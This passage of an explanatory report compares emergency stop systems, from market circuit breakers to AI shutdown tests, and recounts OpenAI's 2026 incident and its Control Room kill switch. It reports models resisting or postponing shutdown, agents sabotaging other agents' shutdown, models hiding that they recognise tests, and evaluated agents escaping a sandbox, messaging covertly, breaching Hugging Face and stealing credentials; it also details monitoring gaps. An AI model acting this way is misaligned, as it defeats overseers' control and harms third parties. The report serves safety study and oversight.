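Britain kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked ten trading firms against it in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA used the firms' self-assessments and validation reports, data requests and meetings, according to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Most firms understood their duties, but Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses in testing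 and in the release of new algorithms, more than seven years after the rules took effect. An inspector who works from documents depends on the firm's own account of its tests, and lawmakers drafting shutdown requirements for AI companies will have to decide whether that is enough.

### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices fall by a set amount. The first ones, introduced in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points and again when it fell 400. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, covers the history of these rules.

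The thresholds were set in points, so they represented smaller percentage falls as share prices rose. A 250-point fall meant 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by 1996. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a 350-point fall, again about 4.5%, halted the market for the first time. The market had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, starting at 10%, which turned out to be too high. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

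The current thresholds date from 2012 and are based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A central data service compares the index with these thresholds every second. When the index crosses one, the service sends a breach message, and the exchanges send a halt message for every share they list. When the halt ends, the exchanges send resume messages and hold auctions to set new prices. The halt is automatic, so the tests focus on whether messages arrive and firms can process them.

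The exchanges test this four times a year, but taking part was optional for trading firms until 2018. That year the New York Stock Exchange began to require it once a year for firms already designated as testers under Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). Under this SEC regulation, exchanges run coordinated tests of their disaster recovery plans with selected members. The Working Group recommended the same requirement for designated firms at all US exchanges.

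The New York exchange's first proposal to make its rules permanent did not require the exchange itself to take part, and the SEC questioned this. The version it approved, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), requires the exchange to join every industry-wide test. Each designated firm must join at least one a year and attest that it is "able to or [has] attempted to" do four things:

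- receive and process the halt messages;
- receive and process the messages that trading has resumed;
- receive and process the related market data;
- send orders after the halt as it normally would.

A firm that attempts the test and fails can still sign the attestation, but it must report which messages it could not process and, if it knows, why. This makes the attestation more useful than Knight's certificate, because it produces a list of faults. However, the approval does not describe any duty to repeat the test after a repair.

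The exchanges must also send the SEC a report within six months of any real halt, and review the rules after any fall of more than 5%. A compulsory review each time a shutdown system is called on makes an oversight like the one at Salem less likely. Operators there restarted their reactor without noticing that the automatic trip had failed.

Planning a test can expose faults before anyone runs it. In 2019 the exchanges prepared their first rehearsal of the morning after a 20% fall and found that they had different plans for reopening. They also found that, after such a fall, one of the central data services would have rejected the day's official closing prices because it treated them as trades made during a halt. In March 2020, about nine months after the rehearsal, the exchanges agreed to use their usual opening procedures. They tested them that September, after the market had been through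 four real halts.

### The four halts of March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days in less than two weeks.

| Date | Trading halted | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

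The Working Group concluded that the breaker worked as intended. All listed shares, more than 9,000 of them, halted promptly, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each halt and kept it open until all trading resumed.

Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts, nearly all of them on exchanges run by Nasdaq. Nasdaq later changed its systems to remove the delay that had let these trades through, but the rehearsals had not led it to do so sooner.

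The other was CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500. CME did not subscribe to the data service that carries the halt messages. Its staff listened to the conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each threshold was crossed. About 4,400 contracts were traded during the delay, which a rehearsal of the electronic messages could not have measured. The group's four recommendations did not include automating the CME halt.

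The group also identified a single point of failure in detection. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the S&P 500 separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but because it runs all three sites, one mistake in its method could affect them all. The company said it intended to have an independent organisation calculate the index as well.

Trading firms told the group that the first halt caused some confusion because exchanges had different rules about entering and cancelling orders. Regular rehearsals had apparently not fully prepared firms for these differences. The problem eased in the later halts as firms gained experience, and the reopening on 18 March was the fastest.

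Whether the halts also calmed the market is harder to establish. The Working Group thought they did, because prices became steadier afterwards, but the SEC called the evidence inconclusive. Prices normally swing most at the opening and then settle, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading for comparison. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run the breakers, also reached a favourable conclusion in a study it announced as *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Investment Executive reports that the same study found a wider gap between buying and selling prices after the halts, which makes trading more expensive.

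### When people react to the stop

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016 and withdrew it within days. A fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January. Both times it reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming.

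The Chinese breaker worked as designed, detecting each fall and stopping trading. The likely problem was how investors responded. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and someone needs to sell today. If trading stops at 7%, she could be left holding her shares overnight, so she sells now. Her sale pushes the market closer to the limit, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited some evidence that selling in China had intensified near the 7% limit for this reason, and it proposed raising the first American threshold to 10%. The evidence is not conclusive, because investors also had other reasons to sell that week.

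Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the market reopened after its first halt, fell again and reached the second threshold 24 minutes later, which closed it for the day. The exchanges came to believe that having the thresholds so close together might have added to the selling. They then abandoned those thresholds, which were almost the same as China's.

| Breaker | First halt | Market closes for the day | Gap in percentage points |
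|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2%, because it came late in the day | 2.7 |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 |
| United States since 2012 | 7% | 20% | 13 |

The Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March before rebounding, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold. According to Global Trading, the World Federation of Exchanges study found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But a halt at 7% or 13% delays sellers by at most 15 minutes, whereas the 20% threshold closes the market, as China's 7% threshold did. The index has never come near 20% under the present rules, and the group drew no conclusion about that threshold.

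Rehearsals cannot show whether traders rush to sell as prices approach a circuit breaker's limit. The exchanges held their 2019 and 2020 tests of the next-day opening on Saturdays, when the market is closed. Participants could not lose money by selling too late, so they had no reason to rush. Reviews of real falls of more than 5% provide better evidence. Researchers could also pay volunteers according to how well they trade in a simulated market, with and without a breaker, and compare how they behave as prices approach the limit.

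Customers of an AI service might react to an expected shutdown in much the same way, by submitting extra work or copying their data while they still can. Tests on canary workloads would not show this, because no customer depends on them. A company could prevent the rush by stopping the service without warning, but a hospital that relied on it would have no time to switch to something else.

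## Shutdown tests of AI models and of groups of agents

An exchange's computers carry out a trading halt, though investors can react to it. An AI agent may receive a stop order as text, like its other instructions, and may continue its task anyway. Since 2025 researchers have measured how often this happens by sending stop orders to AI models and counting the responses that comply.

Such a test covers only one link of the stop path, the halt, and only halts that rely on the model's cooperation. The researchers decide when to stop the model and make sure the order arrives, so the results don't show whether anyone would detect a dangerous agent, agree to stop it or know how to reach it. An operator can also halt a model without its cooperation, for example by cutting power to its computers. Cooperation still matters, because asking one agent to stop is much less disruptive than switching off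 a data centre, and because some companies now let AI agents supervise other agents.

### Palisade's test with maths problems

This line of work began with a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers recorded resistance if the model still answered later problems. According to ScienceAlert, the models included some from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google, and they worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

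OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction ranked the shutdown above every other instruction.

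Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to comply by continuing to request problems. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Much of the original resistance may therefore have come from a conflict between two instructions, to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible.

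The exact rates are also uncertain. In a small replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The replication's margin of error, from 8% to 22%, is wide enough that the true rates may not differ.

### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

A maths test with one kind of shutdown message covers very few of the conditions in which an operator might need to stop an agent. In October 2026 Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, published a way to turn almost any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

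1. Take a recording that contains the agent's instructions, its messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the recording off at some point in the task.
3. Add a stop request and ask the model under test to respond.

The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the request's digital signature, a code that only the trusted operator could have produced. A successful check proved that the request was genuine, but the model still had to choose whether to stop. The researchers blocked any other commands it issued. Choosing to stop didn't end a running program, so the test measured only the model's choice.

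The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to repair in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a set of sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each and tested seven models with six requests at ten points in the work, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. The table shows how often the models postponed, refused or carried on working.

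| What the request said | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now (no reason given) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| A human overseer has ordered an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| A live system is down and needs the computing resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| The team that asked for the work has cancelled it | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
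| The agent has used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text it processes | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| All requests | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are far below Palisade's, but they leave out responses that were empty or in the wrong format and so neither stopped nor continued the task. In an emergency shutdown, any response other than stopping should count as a failure. By this stricter count, nearly one request in ten failed on Terminal-Bench 2, where the models chose to stop in 90.3% of tests. Some of those agents might have halted anyway, since they had issued no further commands, but an operator could not have confirmed it.

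The stricter count also reduces the apparent benefit of the signature check. Biyani and colleagues counted empty and malformed responses as failures in a smaller set of tests without the check, but not in the tests with it, so their published comparison exaggerates the benefit. The next table counts every response other than a stop as a failure in both sets. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers planted 32 stop requests in files and other data that the agent read while working. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests, since such text could come from anyone.

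| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
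| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Most models stopped more reliably when they could check the signature. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because the longer instructions gave it more ways to answer in the wrong format. Without the check, Gemini stopped for nearly every genuine request but also for 26 of the 32 planted ones, so anyone who could add text to its input could have shut it down. An agent that stops too easily gives its owner a reason to disable the stop, as does a household RCD that trips too often.

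A good result for one model may not hold for another from the same company. In a further test on SWE-bench Verified, with a single direct request to stop and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of 50 tasks, while its Opus 5 always stopped. The timing of the request also mattered. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% when the request came at the start of a task to 2.9% when it came at the end, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

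### Stopping an agent from outside

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, want outsiders to be able to stop a malicious agent whose operator won't switch it off. Outsiders can reach such an agent only through what it reads, so the paper's benchmark, KillBench, places stop messages in web pages and measures whether an agent halts before it completes a harmful task. KillBench has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, and 250 harmless tasks to check whether the messages also disrupt legitimate agents.

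Lee, Kim and Park note that such a stop can fail because the agent never sees the message or because it sees the message and carries on. To measure only the latter, they put the message in the second page that every agent visits, so their halt rates are an upper limit on those outside the test. Success varied greatly with the underlying model, and none of the four types of message they tried spared the harmless agents.

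KillBench and the planted requests in ShutdownMod call for opposite responses to unsigned stop orders. If developers train agents to ignore stop orders without a valid signature, nobody can shut those agents down by planting a forged order, but outsiders also can't stop a malicious agent that way.

### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

Stopping one agent may also depend on how other agents behave. In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown of other models, a behavior they called "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) noted that this could affect companies that use one agent to manage another.

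In September, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested groups of agents in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

The researchers, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, asked the agents only to explore their environment and gave them no task that a shutdown would interrupt, so an unfinished task could not explain the sabotage, as it might have in Palisade's study. *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), an account of the study in the German trade publication etailment, reports that sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was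 a stranger to the others. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it, and presenting shutdown as a routine event reduced it considerably.

Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped the sabotage almost completely, so 38.3% is a poor estimate of the sabotage rate for ordinary commercial agents, which nearly always have work to do. But the rate rose again when the assigned task triggered the shutdown. An agent that manages others might well have such a task, so companies that delegate shutdown to agents have more reason to worry about the result. Groups of agents have also begun to cause trouble outside experiments, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

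There is also a theoretical reason to test agents together, even after testing each one separately. The off-switch game is a mathematical model in which an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, extends the model to several agents and shows that agents that would each accept human intervention on their own may not accept it as a group.

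### What the rates mean

Researchers disagree about why models fail to stop. The most alarming explanation is self-preservation, the idea that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the Stuttgart and Oxford study, the agents' statements seem to suggest a similar motive to protect other agents. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, agents referred to a "right to self-defence" for their partner, and one described the shutdown as attempted murder because the partner would lose data tied to its identity and memory. The researchers stressed that this did not mean the agents were conscious.

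The California team suggested that models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people protect those they care about. Fortune (2026) later reported that the team also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

DeepMind's result, by contrast, suggests that o3 and the others were not protecting themselves. If they had been, the news that a more capable system would replace them should have increased their resistance, but their resistance disappeared. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns a model's own shutdown and the other a partner's, and DeepMind's message also gave a clear reason for the order. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models with the same wording.

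ShutdownMod offers more evidence for ordinary task focus as a cause of non-compliance. Another model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. The agent put its task ahead of the order in 12% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 22% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 26% on SWE-chat. Other agents said they had nearly finished, and some treated the warning about the token budget as a deadline. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

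On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason for non-compliance was doubt about who had sent the order, at 39%. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few of them involved the signature check that would have shown whether the order was genuine. Doubt explains less of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, where 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine.

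In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. This looks like an interface fault, similar to the switch handle that came off at Salem, and clearer instructions might fix it.

These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, 52% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a model's explanation of its output may not be accurate. The sorting also had no category for self-preservation, so any response that gave that reason would probably have fallen under "other", which held between 5% and 12% of the responses.

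Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks critics and advocates of AI safety can agree that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to predicting from this that future systems will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. The models Palisade tested faced a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and he attributes the problem largely to one of the 13, Grok 4. That attribution holds only for runs with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, because without one o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. His objection about the lack of harm is stronger, and it also applies to ShutdownMod and the multi-agent study.

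During an emergency, the cause matters less to an operator, because an agent that keeps deleting files to complete its task does as much damage as one that is avoiding shutdown. Afterwards, the cause determines the repair. Clearer wording may fix a conflict between instructions, and a signature may remove doubt if the agent checks it. Neither would help much if the agent had a goal that shutdown threatened. ShutdownMod tested only goals that the researchers had given the models, so it could not detect any that a model might have acquired in training.

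### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a seized valve, which stays seized in both a test and an emergency, an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The wording and setting of a shutdown test often show the model that it is being tested.

Biyani and colleagues measured how obvious their tests were by asking two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2. SWE-chat, which involves real developers, averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the two models gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. These averages are not the share of tests recognised, and because they come from other models, they don't show whether the model under test recognised any of the tests.

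Much of the judges' suspicion that a session was a test came from the stop request. Before it appeared, the SWE-chat recordings averaged only 0.43. Requests late in a session looked less suspicious than early ones (0.74 against 0.85), possibly because the judges had seen more ordinary work by then. If stop orders mostly occur in tests, a model may also mistake a genuine one for a test.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Lee, Kim and Park cite audits that found Anthropic's Claude Mythos recognising shutdown scenarios as evaluations without saying so in its output.

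If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results could be distorted in either direction. The model might comply because it is being tested, or it might treat the order as part of a puzzle and carry on, when it would have obeyed a real operator. The first error is more serious for safety. A drill in which the agent obeys an order to stop would then reveal as little as Salem's weekly breaker exercises did, and repeating it would add almost no evidence about what the agent does when it believes the order is real.

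Making the test look more like ordinary work reduces the problem, and ShutdownMod can use new recordings as developers produce them, which also keeps the tests out of training data. A company could also stop real agents regularly for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance or a cancelled job, and record how they respond. Stop orders would then be too common for agents to take one as a sign of a test, and the Stuttgart and Oxford results suggest that routine shutdowns also provoke less sabotage. Agents could still tell a routine stop from an emergency if the two orders used different wording or arrived by different routes, so both would need to look the same.

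Even if models could not recognise a shutdown test, the test would begin only when the stop order arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would score as fully compliant.

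## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and the stop system built after it

At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the hard part was getting anyone to send a stop order. Tests of whether a model obeys such an order don't cover this problem, because the researchers send the order themselves. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but they did not shut the evaluation down for good until 19 July.

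The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. In August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the main events, many of them timed to the minute. On the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It describes what the agents did, based on about 1,300 transcripts, but does not cover OpenAI's response, so the evidence about the stop path comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

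### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

Around 26 May an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, describes the team's response as a decision not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI says only that the team saw the activity, so perhaps nobody on the team thought there was a decision to make.

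On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

OpenAI does not give the reason for the advice. One likely explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a suspicious scan from ExploitGym looked like the evaluation working normally. The Google staff who could not tell real pages from drill pages had a similar problem.

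Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, much as Salem's technicians lubricated the latches in January 1983. They then put the same agents back to work, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by evening they had a new message board.

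The next alert in OpenAI's timeline came 11 days later. The problem grew quickly in the meantime, as Wijk and colleagues show. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

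The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended, and OpenAI's timeline records no order to stop them, so this cannot be counted as a successful use of an emergency stop.

Hugging Face was the first to cut off the agents' access, starting before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The matching credentials helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

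The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores and created a new administrator account.

### Which links were slow

| Period | What took the time | Link | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
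| 26 May to 5 July | A team's observation did not reach the leaders who handled incidents | Decide | About 40 days |
| 27 June to 5 July | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue | Decide | 8 days |
| 8 to 19 July | No recorded alert about the new message board or the attack on Hugging Face | Detect | 11 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | Responders investigated before they began stopping runs | Decide and deliver | 5 hours 34 minutes |
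| 19 to 29 July | OpenAI shut down the models involved and looked for remaining copies | Halt and confirm | 10 days |

OpenAI does not say when on 19 July someone decided to stop the runs, so the time it took to stop them is unknown. It was at most a small part of the total time. A perfect kill switch would have made little difference in June, because the on-call staff would have advised against using it.

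OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job using the family of research models behind most of the attack was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. The earlier confirmation had relied on an incomplete list of running models.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

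On 18 August OpenAI announced a rule for when to pause a model's activity in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring programs now check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

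On 27 June the staff could let the run continue without proving anything. The new rule reverses that default, and tracing the scan to a known evaluation would not have been enough to keep the run going, because the agents really had carried out the scan. Had the rule applied to the alert of 19 July, it would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stolen secrets. However, both alerts came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the deadline as part of its model monitoring, so a similar alert might not trigger it.

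OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. Detecting the same behaviour doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. A page also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run, which was the problem in June.

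False alarms could lead staff to get around the rule, just as they led people to short out household RCDs. Suppose the monitors send 20 false alerts a week and staff can clear nine in ten of them within half an hour. OpenAI would then pause two runs a week unnecessarily, and a tired responder would have some motive to dismiss a doubtful alert as false. Someone would need to review a sample of the dismissed alerts to find out whether this was happening. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

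In its August report, OpenAI promised to spell out who may pause or terminate an activity and who approves restarting it. A tabletop exercise in which an agent attacks the wrong target during a hacking test could have shown beforehand, with little effort, that these roles had not been spelled out.

### An alert in September

A real incident tested the new arrangements the following month. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model reached an outside chatbot from its training environment, despite restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

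According to OpenAI, the automatic stop's failure caused the delay by "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If a run continues after an alert, the monitoring system may have classified it as harmless, or a stop order may have failed. Salem's operators had the same difficulty interpreting the red light on their status panel.

Detection worked in September, but the automatic halt failed, and its failure confused the staff who were supposed to back it up. This can happen with any automated stop path, because staff who expect software to act tend to wait for it. Proof tests on a harmless training run might have found the fault in the automatic stop, but only a drill in which that stop was deliberately made to fail would have shown whether staff knew when to take over.

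### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that tracks the jobs on its research computers and can cut off their access to models. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives its scope as every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

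1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for an ID. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that it is safe to run.
2. The code attaches the ID to each request for model output and sends the request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on its processors.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
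4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an order, and Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and may request more output. At the next check Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

The stop does not depend on the model's cooperation, unlike the stop messages in ShutdownMod and KillBench. It does not depend on the researchers' code either. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI made this choice because researchers write and change their code independently, whereas the engines have only a few, uniform routes for requests. One order also covers every model and engine the job uses.

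Engines make so many requests that OpenAI keeps recent permissions in a cache, a temporary store. An engine with a cached permission can keep serving a job for a short time after someone orders the job to stop. OpenAI therefore says a job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after the order, and that it is working to reduce this delay to zero.

The size of the job may affect how close a real stop comes to the maximum. Suppose each stored permission lasts 35 seconds and the stop order arrives at a random moment. A job that relies on one stored permission will run for another 17.5 seconds on average. If the job uses n engines that renew their permissions at unrelated times, the average wait until the last one expires is

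35 × n / (n + 1) seconds

which is about 32 seconds with 10 engines and nearly 35 with 100. OpenAI may have arranged its cache differently, but if it works like this, a timed test on a small job would give too optimistic a figure for a large one.

In either case, the 35 seconds are a small part of the time a stop can take. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that they start only when the order reaches Control Room. If the monitoring system takes its full 30 minutes to issue an alert and staff take their full 30 minutes to decide, Control Room accounts for about 1% of the total. Removing the cache delay entirely would shorten such a stop from 60 minutes 35 seconds to 60 minutes.

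### Faults that would show and faults that would stay hidden

If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. OpenAI has accepted that such a fault will interrupt its research. Cloudflare and Google chose the opposite response to this kind of failure after their outages. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, OpenAI's rule already applied to research on frontier models in November, and the company planned to extend it to the remaining research within days.

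In return, some failures are now easier to notice. If the service crashes or loses its network connection, researchers will know within minutes because their jobs will have stopped. Salem's undervoltage release followed the same principle, but it failed when its latch stuck.

Something similar could happen to Control Room if an engine received a refusal and produced output anyway, perhaps because of a bug in a new version. Everyday use would not reveal the fault, because ordinary jobs constantly test whether Control Room can grant permission but seldom require it to refuse. The weekly exercises at Salem had the same weakness. Engineers can test a refusal by running a canary workload on each kind of engine, stopping it, and checking that its output ends within 35 seconds and does not resume.

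The stop would not work on an engine that never checks Control Room. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, a kind of search that might have found the leftover version before 29 July. The search needs its own proof test. Testers could start a harmless model on an unregistered engine, without telling the team that runs the search, and measure how long the search takes to find it. The result would apply only to the parts of OpenAI's infrastructure where they ran the test.

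OpenAI has published little about how well these measures work. It says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. CIOL reports that the company has not published independent performance results, the number of times staff have used the system, or the number of false alarms that led to a stop. Neither Raj nor ETV Bharat mentions a drill, and neither reports whether engineers measured the 35 seconds under heavy load or calculated it from the cache settings.

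OpenAI's August plan listed automated probes among its detection measures, to check regularly that controls were working as intended. It listed continuous simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models under security testing. The plan did not mention testing whether a stop order works, which would be a natural addition.

### What Control Room leaves out

Control Room covers research only. Raj reports that the systems serving OpenAI's customers are more centralised and already have their own tools for taking a model down. A company-wide shutdown would involve at least two mechanisms, probably with different staff and different routes for the order, and a successful test of Control Room would not show whether the other one works. It made sense to start with research, because the September alert and the July incident both arose there and research models often run with fewer safeguards.

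Cutting off a model's output also does not undo what an agent has already done. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that agents had created, and disable 311 folders that the agents had used for messages. All of these would have survived a Control Room stop. If an agent had started a program that deletes files one after another, that program would also keep running after the engine refused the agent's next request, because it needs no further output from the model.

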